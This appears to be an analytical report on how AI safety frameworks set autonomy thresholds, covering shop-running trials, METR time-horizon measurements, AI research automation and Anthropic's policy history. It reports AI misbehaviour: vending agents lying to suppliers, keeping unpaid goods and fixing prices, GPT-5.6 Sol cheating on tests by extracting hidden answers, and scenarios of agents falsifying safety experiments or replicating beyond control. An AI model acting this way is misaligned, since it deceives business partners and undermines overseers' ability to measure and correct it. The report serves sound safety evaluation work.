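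Some of the simulated profit depends on conduct that might not work with real suppliers. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, proposed or joined price-fixing schemes and then broke 11 truces. However, a high score does not require dishonesty. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, and Andon Labs says it never lied.

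Real shops have been harder for AI models to run. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but it lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model for the job.

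In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, more capable models and better tools made the shop profitable, though legal problems and manipulation by customers persisted, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. The same month, a similar kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* started with $1,000 and went broke after its agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, as Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes. One profitable office shop is therefore weak evidence that an agent could pay for itself when dealing with strangers.

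The most ambitious trial, which is still running, is a shop in San Francisco that Andon Labs opened in April 2026 with a budget of $100,000. An agent called Luna, built on Claude, chooses the stock, sets the prices and plans the staff's shifts. After about five months the shop had taken in roughly $20,000 and had just over $60,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The AI alone cost about $20,000, roughly as much as the shop's entire revenue.

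The shop's real losses are probably larger than these accounts show. The accounts imply spending of about $60,000. *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, in Entrepreneur, puts the rent at $7,500 a month. Over five months, that would leave only about $2,500 for stock and three employees after the AI bill, so Andon Labs is presumably covering some costs from elsewhere. (The article also says the shop is down $62,000, but that may be the money left, not the money lost.) A human manager might also have struggled to cover the rent, but perhaps would have avoided pricing mistakes such as charging $48 for a $25 book.

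Luna's other failures matter more to whether an AI could operate independently. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. For months, it gave only warnings and extra training to an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. The company's co-founder says agents often fail to act without a direct prompt. Andon Labs has also stepped in several times over employment law. An agent with no owner would have nobody to remind it or correct its legal mistakes.

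### Income as a threshold

If these problems disappeared and Luna made a profit, it would meet the break-even condition, but nobody would have much reason to be alarmed, because Andon Labs holds the lease, formally employs the staff and could cancel the company card. Many developers want agents to earn money, and some want them to cover their own costs. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents trade on blockchains and spend their revenue on processors, storage and other agents' services without human intervention. A threshold based only on whether a model could cover its costs would class an agent running a profitable shop as out of control, even if it were still under human control.

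The two cases differ in who controls the proceeds. Qu and colleagues describe several arrangements for an agent that copies itself. All the copies might share a wallet with the developer, who can cut off their funds by withdrawing the money. Each copy might instead keep its own wallet and all its earnings, which leaves the developer with no financial control over it. In a mixed version, copies keep what they need and pass part of the surplus to the developer. The same model could run under any of these arrangements.

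That is awkward for a safety framework, because capability thresholds apply to models, while control of the proceeds depends on how a model is deployed. A developer can promise never to give an agent its own wallet, but that promise doesn't bind someone who steals the weights. The relevant ability is earning and keeping money while the owner, the bank and the cloud provider are all trying to stop the AI. Neither Vending-Bench nor Luna's shop tests this.

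An income threshold would also miss some dangerous systems. Palisade's agents acquired computing power without earning anything, and a criminal group or an enthusiast could pay an agent's bills.

This may be why the main definitions include resource acquisition as only one component. ARC Evals' definition of ARA also includes copying and adaptation, and resource acquisition is one of RepliBench's four domains. According to Pan and colleagues, Google DeepMind's tests for self-proliferation combine it with maintaining a network of agents and self-improvement. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers contain a clause on resources. Qu and colleagues put self-funding at the second of four levels, below replication and adaptation.

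Nobody can safely release an AI agent to test whether it could pay for itself while evading the police. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead inferred the risk of rogue replication largely from the length of the software tasks the model could complete on its own.

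## Task completion: the length of work a model can finish alone

METR could draw that inference because a time horizon reduces a model's results on many unrelated tasks to one number, expressed in hours of human work. The hours measure how difficult the work is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work unsupervised for two hours, though people often read it that way. When a model succeeds at a task, it is typically several times faster than a person.

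### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out which of four files is a script, takes three seconds. Fixing the faulty input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

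The researchers first timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts at the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean. Failed attempts did not count, and people failed almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable times and estimated the length instead.

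They then ran each model about eight times on each task and recorded every run as a success or a failure. For tasks that produced a score, they set a pass mark based on what people had achieved.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and what matters is how many times longer, not how many hours. Kwa and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near 100% to near 0%, to the logarithm of task length:

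*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. The fit gives each model its own values of *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 80% on the same curve.

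### A worked example

In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks 4 hours 49 minutes long and an 80% chance of completing tasks 27 minutes long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points determine the whole curve relating task length to the chance of success.

The arithmetic is easier in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. With natural logarithms in the formula, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^β. At an 80% success rate the odds are 4 to 1, so (289/27)^β = 4 and β = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. The odds therefore fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length.

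The curve implies that a model with a horizon of 289 minutes, just under five hours, would complete about one in three 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success on a task of that length (960 minutes) are (289/960)^0.58, or about 0.5, which is one success for every two failures.

That rate is high for a task more than three times as long as the horizon, because Opus 4.5's success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but Opus 4.5's was almost 11 times shorter. With a ratio of five, the same calculation would give about one in four.

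### The newest measurements

The model and task suite in this example are now old. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a suite of 228 tasks, which raised the estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon to 320 minutes. The new suite has 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

The change also affected the trend. Kwa and colleagues had found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. On the new suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

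Models soon outgrew the new suite too. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon started at five hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy." In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, and just five of the 228 tasks were that long.

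A further problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it packed its intermediate submissions with exploits that revealed the hidden tests. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

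| How METR scores the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit in the middle row is so high, at more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

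None of the three ways of treating cheating is clearly right for a safety test. A model that finds the answer key might still have been able to do the work, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability, which is more dangerous than overstating it. Cheating also depends on a model's tendencies, and METR believes that the wording of instructions can change how often it happens. The model's tendency to cheat therefore caused a measure intended to capture only ability to vary more than twentyfold.

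### Task length as a safety line

In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, Anthropic set a checkpoint at the ability to autonomously complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint committed Anthropic to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has since replaced the checkpoint with thresholds about AI research.

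On the December 2025 curve, Opus 4.5 would complete about 63% of two-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour ones. Whether that counts as performing "a wide range" of them depends on the success rate the developer requires, which the checkpoint leaves open. The model is past the middle of the two-to-eight-hour range if the required rate is 50%, but falls well short of even the two-hour tasks if it is 80%.

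METR has also used the time horizon as one part of an argument that a model is safe. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks that supplemented the capability measurements in its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. An AI review of the model's reasoning found it unlikely that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through rogue replication or the automation of AI research.

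Three months later, METR applied the same reasoning to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR considered even 20 hours too short for rogue replication, so the uncertainty in the estimate hardly affected its conclusion.

By June 2026 the margin had gone, as the confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon includes 20 hours even when METR counts every cheating attempt as a failure. METR still judged that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement. It based that judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well be right, but these are weaker evidence about autonomous work than a reliable time horizon would have been.

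Changing the tasks can also move a model across a fixed threshold. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on METR's old suite and 214 minutes on the new one. If a safety framework had set its threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it in January 2026, five months after release, without any change to the model.

### What the hours measure

Defining dangerous autonomy by time horizon lets a developer compare models from different years on one scale and project when a future model might reach a given level. The measure also covers abilities that matter in many threat models, such as recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attributed much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes and better tool use.

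In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but objects to measuring their difficulty by how long they take people. One of his examples is a program for matching payments, which took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. The objection is sound for individual tasks, because what takes a person a long time is not always hard for a model. On average, though, human time predicts models' results well, accounting for 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates in Kwa and colleagues' data.

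Differences between tasks of similar length matter more for safety than for charting progress. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate across tasks of that length is therefore a poor guide to any particular one, and a dangerous task could be among those the model always completes.

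There is also a dispute about whose time METR measures. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the results depend on a very small and biased sample of people. Kwa and colleagues themselves found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own software. METR replies that a two-hour task should be understood as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

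Kwa and colleagues reply more broadly that the trend would still matter if every measurement were wrong by a factor of ten. This defends the trend well, because an error that affects all models equally leaves the doubling time unchanged. It is a weaker defence of using a fixed threshold to trigger safeguards. If horizons double every four months, a tenfold error would trigger them about 13 months too early or too late.

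### Long work and dangerous work

METR wants long tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as debugging a complex system where every repair reveals a new fault. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could split the work. This is a sensible way to measure difficulty, but short jobs repeated many times can also cause harm. Palisade's replications, each finished within an hour, are an example. A criminal defrauding ten thousand people would likewise gain little from a model's ability to work on one victim for a month.

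The right success rate also depends on the threat. An agent trying to hide from the police has to be reliable at every step, so the 80% horizon, or something stricter, seems the better guide. METR says it cannot yet measure a 99% horizon accurately, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short. An attacker who can make hundreds of attempts needs far less reliability. Opus 4.5's curve falls to 10% at about 206 hours, or five working weeks, which is more than 450 times its 80% horizon. The 206-hour figure is not a real estimate, since the longest task in the suite took about 30 hours, but it shows how far a threshold can move with the choice of success rate.

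A model's time horizon also depends on the type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less robust data to extend the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software might therefore have a horizon of only minutes on other work that a threat model requires. It might also be dangerously good at something the software tasks do not cover.

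Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can score them. Witkin lists other differences that Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged: the tasks involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely penalize mistakes. An agent trying to survive on its own would face opponents and a limited budget, and one careless payment could expose it.

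Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" to test how much it affects performance. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This suggests that messiness delays dangerous abilities but does not prevent them. The evidence is limited because even the messiest tasks had to be ones that a computer could score.

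### Results from real work

AI companies have begun to publish success rates for tasks that their staff give to agents. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Russian technology site ixbt.com gives these figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a model's training to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that staff may also have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved.

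A logistic curve through the two recent figures would cross 50% at a little over two hours. This looks far below METR's measurements, but the real gap may be smaller, because OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, unlike METR's contractors. If contractors need 5 to 18 times as long, a little over two hours of a researcher's work corresponds to 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is too large for this explanation. He estimates the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear assignments and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. However, Naam derives those estimates from models' scores on a general capability index, not from METR's tests, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. His figures are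 still a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company could safely hand over to a model.

METR has started using longer and less tidy tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest results, published in November. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and others call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

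METR's safety assessments have also moved away from a single number of hours. To evaluate Opus 5.5 before release, METR (2026) used five tasks, including an AI engineering contest and a test of conceptual reasoning. It assessed whether AI research at Anthropic would be dramatically faster with the model, or had already been dramatically faster during the model's development. It did not try to establish whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

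## AI research automation: what would have to speed up

The pace of research at a company depends on its models, its staff, its computers and the work that still needs a person. This makes the pace harder to measure than a time horizon, but closer to what evaluators fear, because the danger in AI research automation comes from the speed of research.

### How faster research could cause harm

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to harm. In one, competition pushes a company to hand most of its research to AI agents. Staff then read less of the code and check fewer results, so they are more likely to miss mistakes. An agent with harmful aims could falsify a safety experiment, plant dangerous goals in the data that trains the next model, or divert processors from an experiment to its own research.

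The other route requires only that research go much faster. Models that can help build weapons or attack infrastructure would then arrive early, perhaps before the company has tested safeguards or governments know that such models exist. In 2025, American and British government institutes tested models only before public release, so they could have missed a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

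Neither route requires a model to escape or copy itself. The agents work on the developer's own servers, and the developer starts as many copies as its processors can run to get more research done. Even obedient agents could produce a dangerous model before anyone is ready for it. Theft or escape would make things worse, because a stolen or escaped system might keep improving elsewhere.

Automation could also help people keep control. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which its staff would not accept for themselves. Researchers who no longer write code could spend the time checking results, though they could also spend it making models more capable. Chan and colleagues suspect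 that safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure. For example, a safety method can appear to have worked when the model is only hiding its misbehaviour.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"AI is automating research" may mean any of four things: AI does a large share of the tasks, AI does one task much faster, researchers get more done overall, or AI itself is improving faster. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, gives the company's figures for the first three. METR estimated the fourth in November 2026 after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors).

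| Quantity | Figure for Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May |
| Speed-up on one task | Claude fixed a fault in about two hours that would normally take two to three days |
| Productivity of researchers | About 4 times as much output, by the median estimate of 130 research staff in March |
| Pace of AI progress | About twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times |

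These figures vary in reliability. The repair is a single example that Anthropic chose, and the company thinks its staff somewhat overestimated their productivity. The code figure covers only one kind of work.

Simple arithmetic shows why the numbers differ. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI can do 80% of the work ten times faster. Those eight weeks shrink to 0.8, but the other two weeks remain, so the project takes 2.8 weeks and runs about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the whole speeds up by

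1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Even if AI did its share of a ten-week project instantly, the remaining work would still take two weeks, so the project could be sped up at most fivefold. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic already faces it, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

This simplified model assumes a fixed list of tasks done one after another, but real researchers change the list when some tasks become quick. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes. The engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years, but the company did not save four years because nobody would otherwise have done the work.

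A second simplified model connects research labour to progress. Researchers share a limited supply of processors for their experiments, and they tend to find the easiest ideas first, so twice the labour usually brings less than twice the progress. If progress grows with the square root of research labour at fixed computing power, doubling the labour makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour. The project speed-up of 3.6 in the first model, applied to all of a company's research, would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. The square root is an illustration, as nobody has established the true relationship.

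Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which faster research does not provide. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, while the computing power used in training grows four to five times a year. Together these amount to about 3.8 doublings a year, 1.6 of them from algorithms. If computing power kept growing as before, algorithmic progress would have to run about 3.4 times as fast to double this combined rate. Under the square-root model, that would take 11 times the research labour.

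Linch (2026) argues for this reason in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that METR's doubling understates how much AI is speeding up research work. That may be right, but 11 times is far more than the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported in March. Either the gain has grown a great deal since then, the square-root model is too pessimistic, or something besides AI contributed to the doubling.

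### Tests with a fixed goal

RE-Bench, which METR introduced in 2024, was an early test of research ability. It has seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a program run faster. Agents and human experts work on them under time limits, and a program scores the results. Agents have since become much better at such work. According to a review of developers' own reports by Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but still fail most complex debugging problems.

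Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

The figure of 52 measures how much faster the finished code runs, not how much faster research goes, so it can't be used as *k* in the formula above. It also depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real training speed-up and recommends using it only to compare models with one another and with people. That comparison is still striking, because the models went from slightly below the human result to far above it within a year.

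In another Anthropic experiment, agents chose their own methods for finding out how well a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

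Anthropic also tested models' judgement by asking what they would do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models may therefore be useful for catching researchers' mistakes, but these results are not evidence that they have better judgement overall.

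### Research without a fixed goal

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on two research questions without giving it a score to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model learned from. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model credit, extra money for processors and full internet access to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

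They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the 11 who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents mainly lacked judgement about which ideas to pursue and for how long. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors', but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers found many of the flaws, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all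 the same mistakes when the researchers gave it one of the questions.

Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have since come out. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Even so, both graders confidently rejected the papers, and the consistency of the failures suggests that they were not specific to one model or its software.

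It is less clear how much these failures would slow AI progress. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. It estimates that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. In the first simplified model, that would allow a speed-up of more than ten times if AI did everything else almost instantly. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much leading companies depend on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, an agent that cannot write a publishable paper could still greatly speed up AI development.

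### Whether the speed-up would feed itself

A faster pace is more dangerous if it keeps increasing. Cunningham, of METR, and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. Even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow down, because new ideas might become harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them.

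Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- **The return to research**, or how quickly algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is 1.
- **The effect of capability on research**, or how much each gain in capability adds to research effort. Nobody has measured it directly.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability.** Making algorithms about 2.7 times more efficient adds roughly 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

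The unknown number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to add more than about 15% to research productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough comparison using the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not shown a clear benefit to engineers from using AI. If Anthropic's staff now get four times as much done, their productivity has risen by an average of 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

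On these figures, the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining. But if the early points added little, the later ones must have added more than average. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

An acceleration in AI research could also stop partway. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that stage need no computing power at all, training would still need half as much as before. Shortages of data or of processors for experiments could have a similar effect. AI might also become much better at tasks that a computer can score, such as optimising code, but improve more slowly at the tasks that matter in most other work.

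METR's November assessment found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles in the coming year, but found that AI could not yet make very large, fully autonomous contributions to the key stages of training, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong.

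*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for an epidemic. It compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into AI research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. In the paper's model, compounding can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid without compounding.

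### Proposals for measuring it

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures because they think benchmarks can show that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is. Some track the extent of automation, such as the number of researchers a company employs and the share of its computing power used to run its own agents. Others track oversight, including how often AI systems try to subvert research and how many defects remain in their work after different levels of human review. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together, since more AI involvement in major decisions would be especially worrying if defects were rising too.

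Much of this information is not public. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research. They suggest randomised experiments to measure how much a more capable model adds to researchers' output. They also suggest asking managers what they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the computing power, as a cheap way to find out which of the two limits progress.

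OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups its measurements into inputs, the research process and outputs. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. This is an input, so it doesn't measure how much research was produced. The median researcher also said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months.

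That answer is close to a threshold that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2025. They count most of a company's research and engineering as automated once losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. OpenAI asked about individual teams and a short period, so its question is not a proper test of this threshold, but it shows that a company could run a proper test with little effort.

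Clymer and colleagues' other threshold concerns the pace of progress. Agents would cross it if they could reach catastrophic capabilities, such as weapons that could kill tens of millions, within about a year, with help from only a handful of people and "little compute". Here "little compute" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, and few thieves would have anything near that upper limit.

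### The case for and against making it the main line

The best argument for a threshold on AI research automation is that it can warn a company that it will reach the other thresholds sooner than planned. Suppose a company expects a model that can help design a biological weapon in two years, and its safeguards will take two years to build. If the pace of progress doubles, the model arrives in one year, when the safeguards are half built. With only a threshold for biological weapons, the company would not learn that its schedule had become too slow. Clymer and colleagues think most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

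The threat model for AI research automation requires fewer assumptions than the one for self-replication, because leading AI companies are openly trying to automate their research, whereas none of them wants its models to spread across the internet. Companies can also measure automation during ordinary work, without imitating a criminal operation or releasing an agent into the world.

One objection to a threshold based on the pace of research is that the same ability could speed up safety research and medicine. Crossing the threshold is therefore partly what companies and their customers hope for, which makes it harder to treat as a warning. Another objection is that the pace depends on a company's computing power as well as its model. The same weights might double the pace at a company with large data centres and change little at one with few processors. A pace threshold is therefore a poor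 guide to what someone could do with a stolen copy of the weights, although theft is one of the main reasons developers base thresholds on ability.

It is also hard to tell from outside the company whether the line has been crossed. 80,000 Hours reports that METR's evidence included test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning for that figure from the public report. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. An outsider with only the released models and the public report could not check whether AI caused the speed-up.

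Confirmation of a speed-up may also come late, because a change in pace shows up only after several new models, and evaluators then have to rule out other causes, such as hiring or new data. METR dated the speed-up at Anthropic to about October 2025 and published its estimate 13 months later. In 13 months, a company working at twice its old pace makes progress that would previously have taken more than two years. Safeguards that begin only when the evidence is conclusive would therefore start after the company had built the models they were meant to guard against.

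Developers can act before the threshold is crossed, based on a forecast or signs that it is near, but they must then decide how much uncertain evidence is enough. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold.

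## Anthropic: from replication to the pace of AI progress

The autonomy threshold in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, concerned self-replication. The threshold now concerns how fast AI is improving, and on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in its share prospectus that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through three drafts of the prospectus, and only the last contains that statement.

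The policy is Anthropic's safety framework. Its sets of safeguards are called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is meant to protect a model against misuse and theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and ASL-4 security would also have to stop governments from stealing the weights. These are the versions that changed the threshold most:

| Version | The line | What crossing it led to |
|---|---|---|
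| 1.0, September 2023 | "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", measured as 50% success on a set of tasks | ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically accelerating AI development | Stronger safeguards; replication now led only to more testing and preparation |
| 2.1, March 2025: AI R&D-4 | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
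| 2.1, March 2025: AI R&D-5 | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Planned safety work and public risk reports |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", plausibly because of AI | As in 3.0 |

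### Why replication stopped being the trigger

The 2023 threshold was a version of ARC Evals' ARA. Anthropic planned to test for it with tasks that were simpler than surviving in the real world and would take an expert two to eight hours. It listed five placeholder tasks, but the policy was unclear about whether the 50% threshold applied to those five or to the better tasks that would replace them.

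Anthropic did replace them, though it concedes in its running list of policy updates that the old wording could have required it to amend the policy first (Anthropic, 2026). It also admits finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Version 2.0 made replication part of the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. Anthropic said it had originally wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but no longer thought these abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3. The Fudan experiments later gave this view some support, since freely downloadable models could copy themselves and no outbreak followed.

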